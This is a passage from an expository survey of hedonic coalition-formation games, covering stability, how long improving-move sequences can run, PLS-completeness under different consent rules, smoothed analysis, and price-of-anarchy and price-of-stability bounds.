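Bullinger and Kraiczy's main results are for values drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The probability that a Nash stable partition exists then tends to 0. A rough count shows why. Suppose a partition has $k$ coalitions of about equal size. For a player to stay, its own coalition must be the best of the $k$ and worth at least 0. At least one of the $k$ is worth more than 0 with probability about $1-2^{-k}$, and each is equally likely to be the best, so the player stays with probability about $(1-2^{-k})/k$. There are at most $k^n/k!$ partitions into $k$ coalitions, so the expected number of stable ones is at most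 about

$$\frac{k^n}{k!}\left(\frac{1-2^{-k}}{k}\right)^n = \frac{(1-2^{-k})^n}{k!}.$$

When $k$ is small, the numerator is close to 0, because some player would almost certainly rather be alone. By the time $k$ is around $\log_2 n$, the numerator is no longer tiny, but $k!$ is already large. A full proof must also handle coalitions of unequal sizes.

With vetoes, by contrast, an efficient algorithm by Bullinger and Kraiczy almost always finds a partition that is both individually stable and contractually Nash stable. It first divides the players into 20 batches and, within each batch, forms small groups whose members all value one another at 1/2 or more. It then merges one group from each batch into a larger coalition and finally adds the leftover players.

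The merging is necessary because small groups have too few members to keep everyone else out. With a million players, the first step forms groups of three, and the chance that no member objects to a given outsider is about one in eight. After merging, a coalition has about 60 members, and that chance falls to about $2^{-60}$. The first step gives each player some companions it likes, which helps keep its utility from falling below 0.

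These results suggest that stability is rare more because players can move freely than because their preferences happen to be unlucky. But in the model, players are no more likely to like someone who likes them than someone who doesn't. In half of all pairs, one player likes the other but is disliked in return, as in run-and-chase. Groups in which people mostly like those who like them are closer to symmetric games, where Nash stable partitions always exist.

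### When players change their minds

People who keep facing the same problem may change what they want. Bob might lose interest in Alice if she keeps leaving him, or Alice might come to appreciate his efforts. Boehmer and colleagues model both reactions. A *resentful* player lowers its value for another player by 1 each time that player leaves it, and an *appreciative* player raises its value for another player by 1 each time that player joins it.

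Suppose Bob values Alice at 3, Alice values Bob at −2, and they start apart. If Bob is resentful, his value for Alice falls by 1 each time she leaves him. After she has left three times, it is 0 and he stops joining her. If Alice is appreciative instead, her value for Bob rises by 1 each time he joins her. She leaves after he first joins, when her value is −1, but stays after he joins again, when it is 0.

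Resentment also stops the cycle in the circle of five. Starting from {1,2},{3,4},{5}, player 1 leaves player 2, player 3 leaves player 4, and player 5 leaves player 1. Player 2 would have moved next to join player 1, whom it used to value at 2. But since player 1 left it, player 2 values player 1 at only 1, no more than it values player 3, its current companion. The moves end after three steps at {1},{2,3},{4,5}.

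Boehmer and colleagues prove that resentful players always reach a stable partition in additively separable games if joining requires consent. Each player can lower its nonnegative values only finitely many times. After the last such reduction, players leave only companions who already dislike them, so these companions don't lose. The players they join don't lose either, because they must consent. The number of coalitions that each player prefers to its current one, summed over all players, therefore falls with every further move, and the negative of this sum is a potential for the rest of the sequence.

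The table shows what they establish for additively separable games.

| Who must consent | Resentful players | Appreciative players |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | converge if no mover ends up worse off than alone; otherwise open | open |
| the joined coalition | always converge | open |
| the abandoned coalition | converge if no mover ends up worse off than alone; otherwise open | always converge |

In modified fractional games, free moves can still cycle, whether players are resentful or appreciative. With resentful players, the moves converge if no mover ends up worse off than it would be alone. In simulations by Boehmer and colleagues, free moves with changing values ended quickly.

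The partition the players reach is stable for their final values, but might not have been stable for their initial values. The changes must also be large enough to stop the players from moving. If Bob's value for Alice started at 3 and fell by 1, then 1/2, then 1/4 and so on, it would never drop below 1, and he would chase her forever. In an anonymous game, resentment has no effect, because players care only about the size of their group and not about who left it.

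## How many moves does it take to reach a stable partition?

A potential function guarantees that a sequence of improving moves ends, because no partition can recur. The sequence could still be very long, since 20 players can be partitioned in more than 51 trillion ways. We get a more useful bound by dividing the range of the potential by the smallest amount a move can raise it.

Take a symmetric game in which every value $w_{ij}$ is a whole number. The potential is the sum of the values of all pairs who share a coalition, and it rises by the mover's gain, which is at least 1. It can never fall below the sum of all the negative values or exceed the sum of all the positive ones. The number of moves is therefore at most

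$$\sum_{\{i,j\}} |w_{ij}|.$$

If every two players are either friends, worth 1 to each other, or enemies, worth −1, this is $n(n-1)/2$ moves, or 190 for 20 players.

### The network game

In the network game of Felipe and colleagues, linked nodes are worth $1-\gamma$ to each other and unlinked nodes $-\gamma$. If $\gamma = b/c$ for whole numbers $b$ and $c$, every improving move raises the potential by at least $1/c$. Felipe and colleagues note that the potential lies between $-n^2$ and $n^2$, so there can be at most $2cn^2$ improving moves.

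We can lower this bound by a factor of about four. The potential is at most $1-\gamma$ times the number of links in the network and at least $-\gamma$ times the number of missing links. These two limits are never more than $n(n-1)/2$ apart, so there are at most

$$c\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

moves. With 20 nodes and $\gamma = 0.7$, we have $c = 10$ and a limit of 1,900 moves.

Felipe and colleagues call their bound *pseudo-polynomial* because it is polynomial in the value of $c$ but not in the number of digits needed to write $c$. Changing $\gamma$ from 0.7 to 0.7071 adds only three digits but raises $c$ from 10 to 10,000 and the limit from 1,900 to 1.9 million. The distinction doesn't matter when $\gamma$ is fixed, because $c$ is then a constant and the bound grows only as $n^2$. At $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, all gains are whole numbers and $n^2$ moves are always enough.

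### A bound that works for every γ

An elementary argument, which goes beyond the result of Felipe and colleagues, removes $c$ from the bound altogether. Suppose a move gives a node $\Delta d$ more links and $\Delta n$ more companions, counting losses as negative. The node gains $\Delta d - \gamma\,\Delta n$, so whether the move is improving depends on the sign of $\Delta n$:

- If $\Delta n > 0$, the move is improving exactly when $\gamma < \Delta d/\Delta n$.
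- If $\Delta n < 0$, the move is improving exactly when $\gamma > \Delta d/\Delta n$.
- If $\Delta n = 0$, the move is improving exactly when $\Delta d > 0$, whatever $\gamma$ is.

Felipe and colleagues call the ratio $\Delta d/\Delta n$ the *familiarity index* of the move. A node has at most $n-1$ companions before and after a move, so we can write this ratio as a fraction whose denominator is at most $n-1$. Two values of $\gamma$ therefore give the same improving moves if no such fraction lies between them or equals either of them.

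If $\gamma$ is itself one of these fractions, then $c \le n-1$. Otherwise, let $a/b$ and $a'/b'$ be the nearest such fractions below and above $\gamma$. The fraction

$$\frac{a+a'}{b+b'}$$

always lies strictly between them, and its denominator is at most $2(n-1)$. Replacing $\gamma$ with this fraction changes the size of the gains but not which moves are improving. The players can make the same sequences of moves as before, so we can apply the previous bound with $c \le 2(n-1)$. There are at most

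$$2(n-1)\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2} = n(n-1)^2 < n^3$$

moves, for every starting partition and every order of moves.

With 20 nodes, $\gamma = 0.7071$ lies between 12/17 and 5/7, the nearest fractions with denominators up to 19. We can replace $\gamma$ with 17/24, which is also between them, and this lowers the bound from 1.9 million moves to $24 \times 190 = 4{,}560$. The same replacement works for $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{2}$, so the bound also covers the irrational values that Felipe and colleagues leave open.

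### Arbitrary weights

The replacement works because the links are unweighted, so a gain depends on only two small whole numbers. In a general symmetric game, each pair can have its own value, which can be very large. A 30-digit number is easy to write down, but a bound equal to the sum of such numbers is useless in practice.

Some games need that many moves. The known examples come from *local max-cut*, the problem of dividing the nodes of a weighted graph into two sides so that switching any single node would not raise the total weight of the links between the sides. This is a party affiliation game in which all values are negative, because each player wants as little weight as possible on its own side. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos, 2022) cites a theorem by Monien and Tscheuschner that for every $k$, there is a graph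 with on the order of $k$ nodes, each with at most four links, and a starting division from which every sequence of improving switches moves some node $2^{k+1}$ times.

Players in a hedonic game can form more than two coalitions, but Gairing and Savani show how to prevent this. They add two players, called supernodes, who dislike each other so strongly that they never stay together. Every original player values each supernode at $W$, which is larger than the sum of the absolute values of all the original weights. No player will then stay in a coalition without a supernode, so every stable partition has exactly two coalitions. When a player switches between them, it loses $W$ from one supernode and gains $W$ from the other, so its net gain is the same as in the party affiliation game.

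If the supernodes start in different coalitions and the other players are divided as in the theorem, the hedonic game allows exactly the same improving moves as the original graph. Some symmetric games therefore have starting partitions from which every sequence of improving moves to a stable partition is exponentially long.

### Finding a stable partition by other means

A computer looking for a stable partition could start from a different partition than the players do, or use a method that doesn't involve moves at all. Whether any such method is fast for all symmetric games is a question about the class PLS (polynomial local search).

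A problem belongs to PLS if there are three fast procedures: one that produces a starting solution, one that computes the value of any solution, and one that finds a better neighboring solution or confirms that there is none. The goal is to find a solution with no better neighbor. For a symmetric game, we can start with the singleton partition, use the potential as the value, and check every move from the current partition, of which there are at most $n(n-1)$.

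A problem in PLS is *PLS-complete* if we can quickly translate every other problem in PLS into it and translate the local optima back. A fast algorithm for one PLS-complete problem would therefore give us a fast algorithm for every problem in PLS. Local max-cut is PLS-complete, and so is finding a stable outcome of a party affiliation game. We can use the supernodes to translate any party affiliation game into a symmetric hedonic game whose Nash stable partitions match the stable outcomes of the original, so finding a Nash stable partition is PLS-complete too.

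Nobody has proved that PLS-complete problems lack fast algorithms. If P equaled NP, every problem in PLS would have one, because a computer can quickly check whether a solution is a local optimum. A proof that no fast algorithm exists would therefore show that P does not equal NP, a question that Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, still counted as unsolved in November 2026. Gairing and Savani noted in 2015 that a fast algorithm for a PLS-complete problem would also solve simple stochastic games, then a long-open problem about a class of two-player games of chance. The exponential lower bounds on sequences of moves hold whether or not PLS-complete problems have fast algorithms.

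PLS-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. Gairing and Savani point out that if any problem in PLS were NP-hard, then NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. Symmetry changes the kind of difficulty because a Nash stable partition always exists in a symmetric game, but deciding whether one exists in a general additively separable game is NP-complete.

### How consent changes the difficulty

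Requiring consent rules out some moves, so more partitions are stable. Whether this makes a stable partition easier to find depends on who must consent. The table gives Gairing and Savani's results for symmetric games. Under the sum-out rule, a player can leave only if its companions' values for it add up to at most 0.

| Restriction on leaving | Free entry | Veto on entry | Vote on entry |
|---|---|---|---|
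| none | PLS-complete | PLS-complete | PLS-complete |
| sum-out rule | PLS-complete | polynomial | open |
| veto | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| vote | open | polynomial | polynomial if both quotas exceed 1/2 |

Finding a Nash stable or individually stable partition is therefore PLS-complete, while finding a contractually Nash stable or contractually individually stable one takes polynomial time.

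A veto on leaving makes the problem easy in a symmetric game because liking is mutual. Suppose players never join a coalition in which they like nobody, since being alone is at least as good. Whenever a player joins others, they like at least one of them, who likes them back. Each will veto the other's departure, so neither ever moves again. A player can therefore go off alone at most once and join others at most once, so $n$ players make at most $2n$ moves in total.

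If both leaving and joining are subject to vetoes and everyone starts alone, each player moves at most once, whatever the order of moves, because nobody in a group can leave. Every player who joins a coalition likes someone there, and a player who is joined while alone likes the newcomer.

A veto on entry alone doesn't keep players in place this way, because a player can leave friends for better friends. When only two coalitions are allowed, Gairing and Savani still find an individually stable partition quickly. They first arrange the players who have enemies so that each has an enemy in the other coalition who will veto a switch. They then use a standard minimum-cut algorithm to divide the remaining players, who have no enemies, so that their total utility is as high as possible. None of these players can then gain by switching.

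With an unlimited number of coalitions, the problem is PLS-complete, but the proof is much harder than for Nash stability. It begins with *circuit flip*, the original PLS-complete problem, in which the goal is to raise the number that a logic circuit outputs by changing one input at a time. Gairing and Savani simulate two copies of the circuit with a party affiliation game. One copy holds the current solution while the other computes a better one, and the game is stable only when no better one exists. They build this game so that each player dislikes at most one other, then replace each dislike with a small group of extra players whose preferences have the same effect without triggering a veto. Their construction uses five coalitions, and they leave open how hard the problem is with a limit of three or four.

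Under the sum-out rule, a player with positive utility cannot move, but this does not make the problem easier when entry is free. Gairing and Savani prove this by giving each player in a max-cut game a bonus from two supernodes. Suppose a player's links to its own side have total weight −3 and its links to the other side have total weight −2. A bonus of 2.75 on either side makes its utility −0.25 where it is and 0.75 if it switches. With whole-number weights, a bonus of 1/4 plus half the absolute value of the player's total weight makes its utility negative before any improving switch and positive after it, so the rule never blocks such a switch.

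Voting on both sides makes the problem easy for a different reason. We can score a partition by the number of pairs of friends who share a coalition minus the number of pairs of enemies who do. If a move needs more than half the votes in each affected coalition, it adds more friendships than enmities to the coalition the player joins and removes more enmities than friendships from the one they leave, except where nobody votes. An improving move always has at least one voter, so each move raises the score by at least 1. There can therefore be at most $n(n-1)/2$ moves, however large the values are.

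### Long sequences in easy problems

PLS-completeness concerns how hard it is to find a solution by any algorithm, not only by following a sequence of moves. Many proofs of PLS-completeness also show that, from some starting points, every sequence of moves to a solution is exponentially long. Such sequences do not show that a problem is PLS-complete, because they also occur in problems that other methods solve quickly.

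Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy (2026), in *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP*, arrange $2n+1$ variables in a line. Each variable takes one of five values, and the score depends on the values of neighboring variables. From their chosen starting point, exactly one change improves the score at each step, and it raises the score by 1. The sequence ends after $2^{n+3}-7$ steps, which is 8,388,601 for 41 variables ($n = 20$).

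A different method finds the best solution almost immediately. It works along the line and records the best score so far for each value of the current variable. It checks only 25 combinations for each pair of neighbors, or 1,000 in total. If each variable has only two possible values, the number of steps in any sequence grows at most quadratically with the number of variables.

This is a potential game but not a hedonic game, because a variable's contribution depends on its neighbors' exact values, not just on whether they match. Local max-cut is closer to hedonic games, and Heimann and colleagues summarize how the two kinds of difficulty depend on the number of links at each node.

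| Maximum links per node | Sequences of improving moves | Finding a local optimum |
|---:|---|---|
| 3 | always at most on the order of $n^2$ | polynomial |
| 4 | all exponentially long from some starts | PLS-completeness is open |
| 5 | all exponentially long from some starts | PLS-complete |

The supernode construction does not carry these limits over to hedonic games, because it links each supernode to every player. According to Giannakopoulos and colleagues, the complexity of symmetric hedonic games with few links per player is open.

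### Does it help to choose the best move?

Players in a better-response sequence may make any improving move. Best response can mean either that each player who moves takes its own best option, or that the move made at each step is the one with the largest gain among all players. Neither kind of best response is always faster.

The earlier four-node network at $\gamma = 0.1$ has a two-move and a three-move route from {0,3},{1},{2} to the grand coalition. Only nodes 1 and 2 can improve at the start, and each gains more by joining the other than by joining nodes 0 and 3. They therefore pair up under either kind of best response and follow the three-move route, with gains of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7.

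Players can take the two-move route, with gains of 0.8 and 1.7, only if they accept the smaller gain first. The greedy first move creates a second group, and node 0 leaves node 3 to join it, so it takes two more moves to reunite everyone.

Always choosing the move with the largest gain can also lead to a stable partition in fewer moves. Suppose four nodes are all linked to one another, with $\gamma = 0$, and each starts alone. If the largest gain always comes first, the nodes join one growing group in three moves, with gains of 1, 2 and 3. If they form two pairs first, one node must leave its partner for the other pair before the partner follows, which takes four moves in total, with gains of 1, 1, 1 and 3.

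With weighted links, players who accept any improvement can make exponentially more moves than players who always choose their best option. One example uses a max-cut graph with an exponentially long sequence of improving switches, but lets players form any number of coalitions and has no supernodes. All values are negative, so every player's best option is to be alone, and players who always choose it move at most once each. But switching between the two original sides still improves a player's position whenever it did in the max-cut game, so players who accept any improvement can follow the whole exponential sequence. The singleton partition is stable, so this is another case where a stable partition is easy to find but the sequences of moves can be very long.

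With the supernodes added, every sequence of moves from the given start is exponentially long, so players can no longer avoid this by choosing their best moves. For the unweighted network game, Felipe and colleagues leave open whether best response has a smaller worst-case bound than better response.

### Small random changes to the weights

An exponentially long sequence of moves must include many moves with tiny gains. Let $S$ be the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. The potential has a range of at most $S$, so at most 1,000 moves can each raise it by $S/1000$ or more. In a sequence of a billion moves, almost all the gains must be far smaller. Such small gains require weights that nearly cancel in many different combinations, which may be unlikely outside carefully constructed examples.

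*Smoothed analysis* makes this idea precise. An adversary chooses the game, including a probability distribution for each weight, and the weights are then drawn independently. They lie between −1 and 1, and their densities are at most $\phi$. The larger $\phi$ is, the less noise there is and the more closely the adversary can fix the weights. Smoothed analysis measures the expected number of moves under the worst choice of distributions.

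Giannakopoulos and colleagues answer it for symmetric hedonic games. If the game has $n$ players and $m$ links with random weights, and no player has more than $\Delta$ links, the expected number of moves is at most on the order of

$$3^{\Delta}\,n\,m^2\,\phi.$$

The bound holds for every starting partition and every way of choosing the improving moves. It is polynomial if $\Delta$ grows no faster than the logarithm of $n$. For example, if each player has at most $\log_2 n$ links, $3^\Delta$ is at most about $n^{1.59}$.

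The proof again compares the range of the potential with the smallest gain, which is now random. When a player moves, each of its links can enter its coalition, leave it or be unaffected, so there are at most $3^\Delta$ formulas for its gain. Each formula adds and subtracts some of the weights. If we fix all but one of the weights in a formula, the gain is between 0 and $\varepsilon$ only if the last weight falls in an interval of length $\varepsilon$, which has probability at most $\phi\varepsilon$. Across all $n$ players, the probability that some move has a positive gain below $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most $n\,3^\Delta\phi\,\varepsilon$. If no gain is that small, there are at most $m/\varepsilon$ moves.

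The results are stronger for local max-cut, which has only two sides. For arbitrary graphs, *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2019) proves a bound of $\phi\,n^{O(\sqrt{\log n})}$, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. If every pair of nodes has a random weight, *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (Bibak, Carlson and Chandrasekaran, 2018) proves a polynomial bound of about $\phi\,n^{7.83}$. Both results apply directly to party affiliation games, which are the same problem with the signs of the weights reversed.

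These bounds carry over less well to hedonic games. Maximizing the weight inside coalitions is the same as minimizing the weight between them, so a symmetric hedonic game is a max-cut problem with reversed signs and up to $n$ sides. Bibak and colleagues also have a polynomial bound for three sides when every pair has a random weight, but its exponent is about 99. Their bound for $k$ sides on arbitrary graphs has an exponent that grows at least as fast as $k^2$. At $k = n$, this bound exceeds the total number of partitions, so it is no help. The bound of Giannakopoulos and colleagues does not depend on the number of sides, so it avoids this problem, but it becomes exponential when players have links to most of the others.

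Noise also helps less when several players can move together. *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (2023) shows that some smoothed instances need more than polynomially many steps if up to three nodes can switch sides at once.

### Games without symmetry

Without symmetry, free moves, which need nobody's consent, may never end. Moves that harm nobody in either coalition always end because each one raises total utility, but this general argument allows exponentially many of them. In a symmetric game where everyone starts alone, such moves end after at most $n$ steps, because a player who joins a friend can't leave again without harming that friend.

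One-sided liking removes this limit. Suppose player 1 values players 2, 3 and 4 at 1, 2 and 3, all other values are 0, and everyone starts alone. Player 1 can join player 4 immediately and stay there, or it can join player 2, leave for player 3, and then leave for player 4. Nobody vetoes these moves, because the other players don't care where player 1 goes. Both routes end in the same partition, the first after one move and the second after three.

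Zech and Bullinger prove that in every additively separable game, some sequence of permitted moves leads from the singleton partition to a contractually individually stable partition, and its length grows only linearly with the number of players. They also prove that in some games, other sequences take exponentially many moves. Letting the players move in any order is therefore not a reliably fast algorithm, and it is unclear how to find a short sequence efficiently. Zech and Bullinger trace the long sequences to certain pairs of values and show that the problem is tractable when a game has few such pairs.

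A polynomial-time algorithm that Zech and Bullinger credit to Haris Aziz and coauthors finds a contractually individually stable partition in any additively separable game without relying on these sequences. However, some players may be worse off in that partition than they would be alone. Moves from the singleton partition avoid this problem because the mover gains and everyone else affected can veto the move, so nobody's utility falls below its starting value of 0.

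## How good are the partitions that the moves reach?

Improving moves in a symmetric game end in a Nash stable partition, but the players may be far worse off there than they could be. *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games* (Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues, 2026) calls such a partition a local maximum of the potential, and another partition may have a much higher potential.

To compare partitions, we add up the utilities of all players. This *total utility*, or social welfare, is

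$$W(\pi) = \sum_{i \in N} u_i(\pi).$$

Let $W^*$ be the highest total that any partition achieves. Two ratios compare it with the totals of stable partitions:

$$\text{price of stability} = \frac{W^*}{\text{highest total of a Nash stable partition}}, \qquad \text{price of anarchy} = \frac{W^*}{\text{lowest total of a Nash stable partition}}.$$

When these totals are positive, both ratios are at least 1. For a class of games, each of these prices is the largest ratio over all games in the class. The price of anarchy bounds the loss at any stable partition where the moves end. Bilò and colleagues study the price of stability because it matters when somebody can propose a partition that the players then accept or leave.

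### The best partition of a symmetric game is stable

In a symmetric additively separable game, total utility is twice the potential, so a partition with the highest total utility also has the highest potential and is therefore Nash stable. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* credits this result to Bogomolnaia and Jackson, and *Computational Complexity of Hedonic Games on Sparse Graphs* (2019) also uses it. The price of stability is therefore 1 whenever the highest total utility is positive.

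A potential alone does not guarantee this result. In the earlier game with four students, a student's utility in a group of one, two, three or four is 0, 2, 3 or 1, respectively. That game has an exact potential, but its only Nash stable partition is the grand coalition, with total utility 4. The highest total is 9, from a group of three and one student alone, so the price of stability is 9/4.

With a weighted potential, the ratio of the best total utility to the total in a Nash stable partition has no upper limit. Take the earlier three-player game with $w_{12} = 1$, $w_{13} = 2$ and $w_{23} = -2$, and multiply player 2's utilities by a positive number $c$. The only Nash stable partition is {1,3},{2}, with total 4, whatever $c$ is. The partition {1,2},{3} has total $1 + c$, which grows without limit as $c$ increases.

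In symmetric games, the partition with the highest total utility is stable, but it is hard to find. *Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2010) reports that maximizing total utility is NP-hard even when preferences are symmetric and contain no ties. Bullinger, Chatziafratis and Shahkar (2025), in *Welfare Approximation in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, prove that getting within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the highest total is also NP-hard, even when the values are severely restricted. If the sum of all the values is nonnegative, however, their randomized algorithm gets within a factor of order $\log n$.

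In a symmetric game, the players could start from that algorithm's partition and make improving moves. Each move raises the total, so they would end in a Nash stable partition at least as good as the starting one, though this might take very many moves.

### Pairs that never merge

Suppose $n = 2m$ players form $m$ pairs of partners. Partners value each other at 1, and any other two players value each other at 1/2. If every pair is a separate coalition, each player has utility 1. A player who joined another pair would get 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which is no improvement, so the partition is Nash stable. In the grand coalition, each player has utility

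$$1 + \frac{2m-2}{2} = m.$$

The grand coalition is therefore $m$ times as good for everyone, but no player moving alone can start a merger. Two partners who moved together into another pair's coalition would each get 2.

With three pairs, {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}, players who start alone can end in either partition.

| Move | Toward separate pairs | Gain | Toward the grand coalition | Gain |
|---:|---|---:|---|---:|
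| 1 | 2 joins 1 | 1 | 2 joins 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 joins 3 | 1 | 3 joins 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 joins 5 | 1 | 4 joins 1, 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | | | 5 joins the group of four | 2 |
| 5 | | | 6 joins the other five | 3 |

The gains add up to 3 on one route and 9 on the other, so total utility ends at 6 or 18. On both routes, every player who moves takes one of its best options. The routes split at the second move, when a player can gain 1 by joining either its partner or the first pair.

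If players who aren't partners value each other at 0.49 instead, this tie disappears, because joining a pair is worth only 0.98. Players who start alone and always choose their best option then form three pairs and stop, with a total of 6. The grand coalition has a total of 17.76, and the players would reach it if one of them accepted the gain of 0.98 at the second move and everyone after that chose their best option.

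The starting partition matters too. With the value back at 1/2, a partition is Nash stable exactly when all its coalitions contain the same number of complete pairs:

- Suppose two partners are in different coalitions, of sizes $s$ and $t$. The partner in the coalition of size $s$ has utility $(s-1)/2$ and would get $(t+1)/2$ by joining the other, so it stays only if $s \ge t+2$. The other partner stays only if $t \ge s+2$. Both conditions can't hold, so partners must be together.
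- Each member of a coalition of $k$ pairs has utility $k$ and would get $l$ by joining a coalition of $l$ pairs. If the numbers differ, someone moves to the larger coalition.

With six pairs, the players can therefore get stuck at a utility of 1, 2 or 3 each, although 6 is possible. If three pairs start as {1,2,3,4},{5,6}, players 5 and 6 each want to join the larger group, and the moves end in the grand coalition.

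### How large the loss can be

This family is the worst case for symmetric additively separable games without negative values. Suppose a Nash stable partition of such a game has $K$ coalitions. No player values the members of another coalition at more in total than its current utility, or it would join them. Summing over all $K$ coalitions shows that a player's utility in the grand coalition is at most $K$ times its current utility. The grand coalition has the highest total utility because no value is negative.

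We can leave out players whose values are all 0, since they don't affect any total. Every remaining player likes somebody, so none of them stays alone. Each coalition then has at least two members, so $K \le n/2$. The price of anarchy is therefore at most $n/2$, and the pairs attain this bound.

Negative values remove this limit. Let players 1 and 2 value each other at 1, as do players 3 and 4. Players 1 and 4 value each other at −1, as do players 2 and 3. Players 1 and 3 value each other at 0.01, as do players 2 and 4. In the partition {1,3},{2,4}, each player has utility 0.01. A player who joined the other pair would have one companion worth 1 and one worth −1, for a utility of 0, so nobody moves. In {1,2},{3,4}, each player would have utility 1, which is 100 times as much. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller positive number makes the ratio as large as we like.

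### What averaging changes

In fractional games, where players average values instead of adding them, stable partitions can be even worse. Bilò and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is at most $n-1$ if the game is symmetric and has no negative values. Let $M_i$ be the highest value that player $i$ gives anyone. In a Nash stable partition, $i$ gets at least $M_i/n$, because it could join the player it values most in a coalition of at most $n$ players. In any partition, $i$ gets at most $M_i(n-1)/n$, which is $n-1$ times as much.

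Losses of this order occur even when the players form a line and each is friends only with its neighbors. With 20 players, the grand coalition is Nash stable and has a total of 1.9, while ten pairs of friends would have a total of 10. The stable coalition here is too large, unlike those in the family of pairs, which were too small.

The price of stability can also be of order $n$. In an example by Bilò and colleagues, one central player has $n-1$ friends who don't know one another. One friendship has a large value $M$ and the others have value 1. Any friend apart from the central player has utility 0 and gains by joining it, so the grand coalition is the only Nash stable partition. With ten players and $M = 1{,}000$, the utilities in the grand coalition add up to 201.6. If the central player and its most valued friend formed a pair and everyone else were alone, the total would be 1,000.

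A veto on entry would make that better partition stable, because the central player has utility 500 in the pair and a newcomer would lower this to about 334. But the eight players left alone get nothing, while the grand coalition gives each of them 0.1. Monaco, Moscardelli and Velaj (2019) study the lowest utility of any player as a measure of quality, because a partition with a high total can be very bad for some players. By that measure, the grand coalition is better.

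If every friendship is worth 1, the price of stability depends on the network. Bilò and colleagues prove the following bounds for fractional games:

| Friendship network | Price of stability |
|---|---|
| tree | 1 |
| bipartite | between 1.0025 and 1.0294 in the worst case |
| no three mutual friends | at most 18/7, about 2.57 |
| any network | at least 2 in the worst case |

They report that Kaklamanis, Kanellopoulos and Papaioannou later raised the last bound to about 2.22, and they leave open whether any constant limits the price for all networks. Improving moves can cycle in fractional games, even in bipartite networks, so players may never reach the stable partitions that these figures describe.

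The modified fractional game leaves the player itself out of the average. *Stable Outcomes in Modified Fractional Hedonic Games* shows that with nonnegative values, the price of stability and the price of anarchy can both still be of order $n$. If every friendship is worth 1, the price of stability is 1, but the price of anarchy is still of order $n$. It falls to at most 2 if we count only partitions that are also stable against joint moves by two players.

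Allowing small groups to act helps in ordinary fractional games too. Demeulemeester and Peters (2024), in *Quantifying Core Stability Relaxations in Hedonic Games*, consider partitions in which no group of at most $q$ players would all gain by forming a coalition of their own. They complete the proof that, in symmetric fractional games, the price of anarchy for such partitions is exactly

$$\frac{2q}{q-1}.$$

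This is 4 for groups of up to two and 3 for groups of up to three, however many players there are. A partition that meets the condition for $q = 2$ always exists. We can find one by repeatedly pairing the two unpaired players who value each other most, as long as that value is not negative. A single player may still want to join one of these pairs, so the partition might not be Nash stable.

### Nash welfare

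Total utility can be high even if some players get nothing, and it gives more weight to players who report larger numbers. *Nash welfare* avoids both problems by multiplying utilities instead of adding them. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* defines it as the geometric mean,

$$\mathrm{NW}(\pi) = \Bigl(\prod_{i \in N} u_i(\pi)\Bigr)^{1/n},$$

and considers only partitions in which every player does at least as well as it would alone, since a product of negative utilities would be meaningless. Taking the root doesn't affect which partition is best, but it makes ratios easier to interpret. If every player gets half its utility in the best partition, the ratio is 2 instead of $2^n$. Multiplying all of one player's values by 10 changes every partition's Nash welfare by the same factor, so the ranking of partitions stays the same.

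Maximizing Nash welfare gives a weaker stability guarantee than maximizing total utility. The paper's example has the same links as the earlier four-node network, in which nodes 0, 1 and 2 form a triangle and node 3 is linked only to node 0. Linked nodes are worth 1 to each other and unlinked nodes −4.

| Partition | Utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Total utility | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| {0,3},{1,2} | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |
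| {0,1,2},{3} | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 6 | 0 |

The first partition has the highest Nash welfare, but it is neither Nash stable nor individually stable, because node 0 gains by joining nodes 1 and 2, who welcome it. The second partition has the highest total and is Nash stable.

If companions can veto a player's departure, node 0 can't leave node 3. More generally, in a symmetric game, every partition with positive Nash welfare is contractually Nash stable, because each player has a companion who likes that player and would veto the departure. This holds even if the Nash welfare is far below the maximum, whereas the guarantee for total utility covers only partitions that maximize total utility.

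Nash welfare can also act as a potential for certain moves. Suppose a friend is worth 1 and an enemy $-n$, and every player starts with positive utility. Then every accepted move that doesn't leave a companion alone raises Nash welfare. For example, take two groups of three friends, and suppose a player who is friends with everyone moves from one group to the other. The product of utilities rises from $2^6 = 64$ to $1^2 \times 3^4 = 81$. These moves can stop at a local maximum, and the paper gives an example in which they can't reach the best partition.

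Finding the highest Nash welfare is NP-hard in these games, even with symmetric values. The paper's algorithm gets within a factor of $n-1$ of the maximum. If a friend is instead worth $n$ and an enemy −1, another algorithm gets within a factor of $2n$ in symmetric games.

### Players on a line

*Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* places each player at a point on a line, which could represent a runner's pace or a voter's political position. Players can form at most $k$ coalitions. The paper considers three costs for a player: the average distance to their companions, the largest distance, and the share of companions farther away than a threshold $\lambda$. Since players now minimize costs, the prices compare the total cost of a stable partition with the lowest possible total.

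With three or more coalitions, the price of anarchy is unbounded for all three costs. For example, suppose four players are at 0, two at 6 and two at 10, and $k = 3$. The partition {0,0},{0,0},{6,6,10,10} is stable under average distance. Players at 6 and 10 have an average distance of 8/3, and joining a pair at 0 would raise it to 6 and 10 respectively. They can't form a fourth coalition, so two of the three coalitions stay at 0. The partition {0,0,0,0},{6,6},{10,10} has zero cost.

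The ratio is infinite here because the lowest cost is 0, so it doesn't measure how much the players lose. The paper acknowledges that an unbounded price of anarchy gives limited insight and suggests studying utilities instead. With only two coalitions, average distances and no cost for being alone, if any partition has cost 0, then every stable partition does. In other games of this kind, the ratio can grow in proportion to $n$.

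The price of stability depends on how players may move. If two players can only swap places, and only when both gain, the price of stability is 1 for all three costs. Swaps keep group sizes fixed, so this result is relative only to partitions with the same group sizes.

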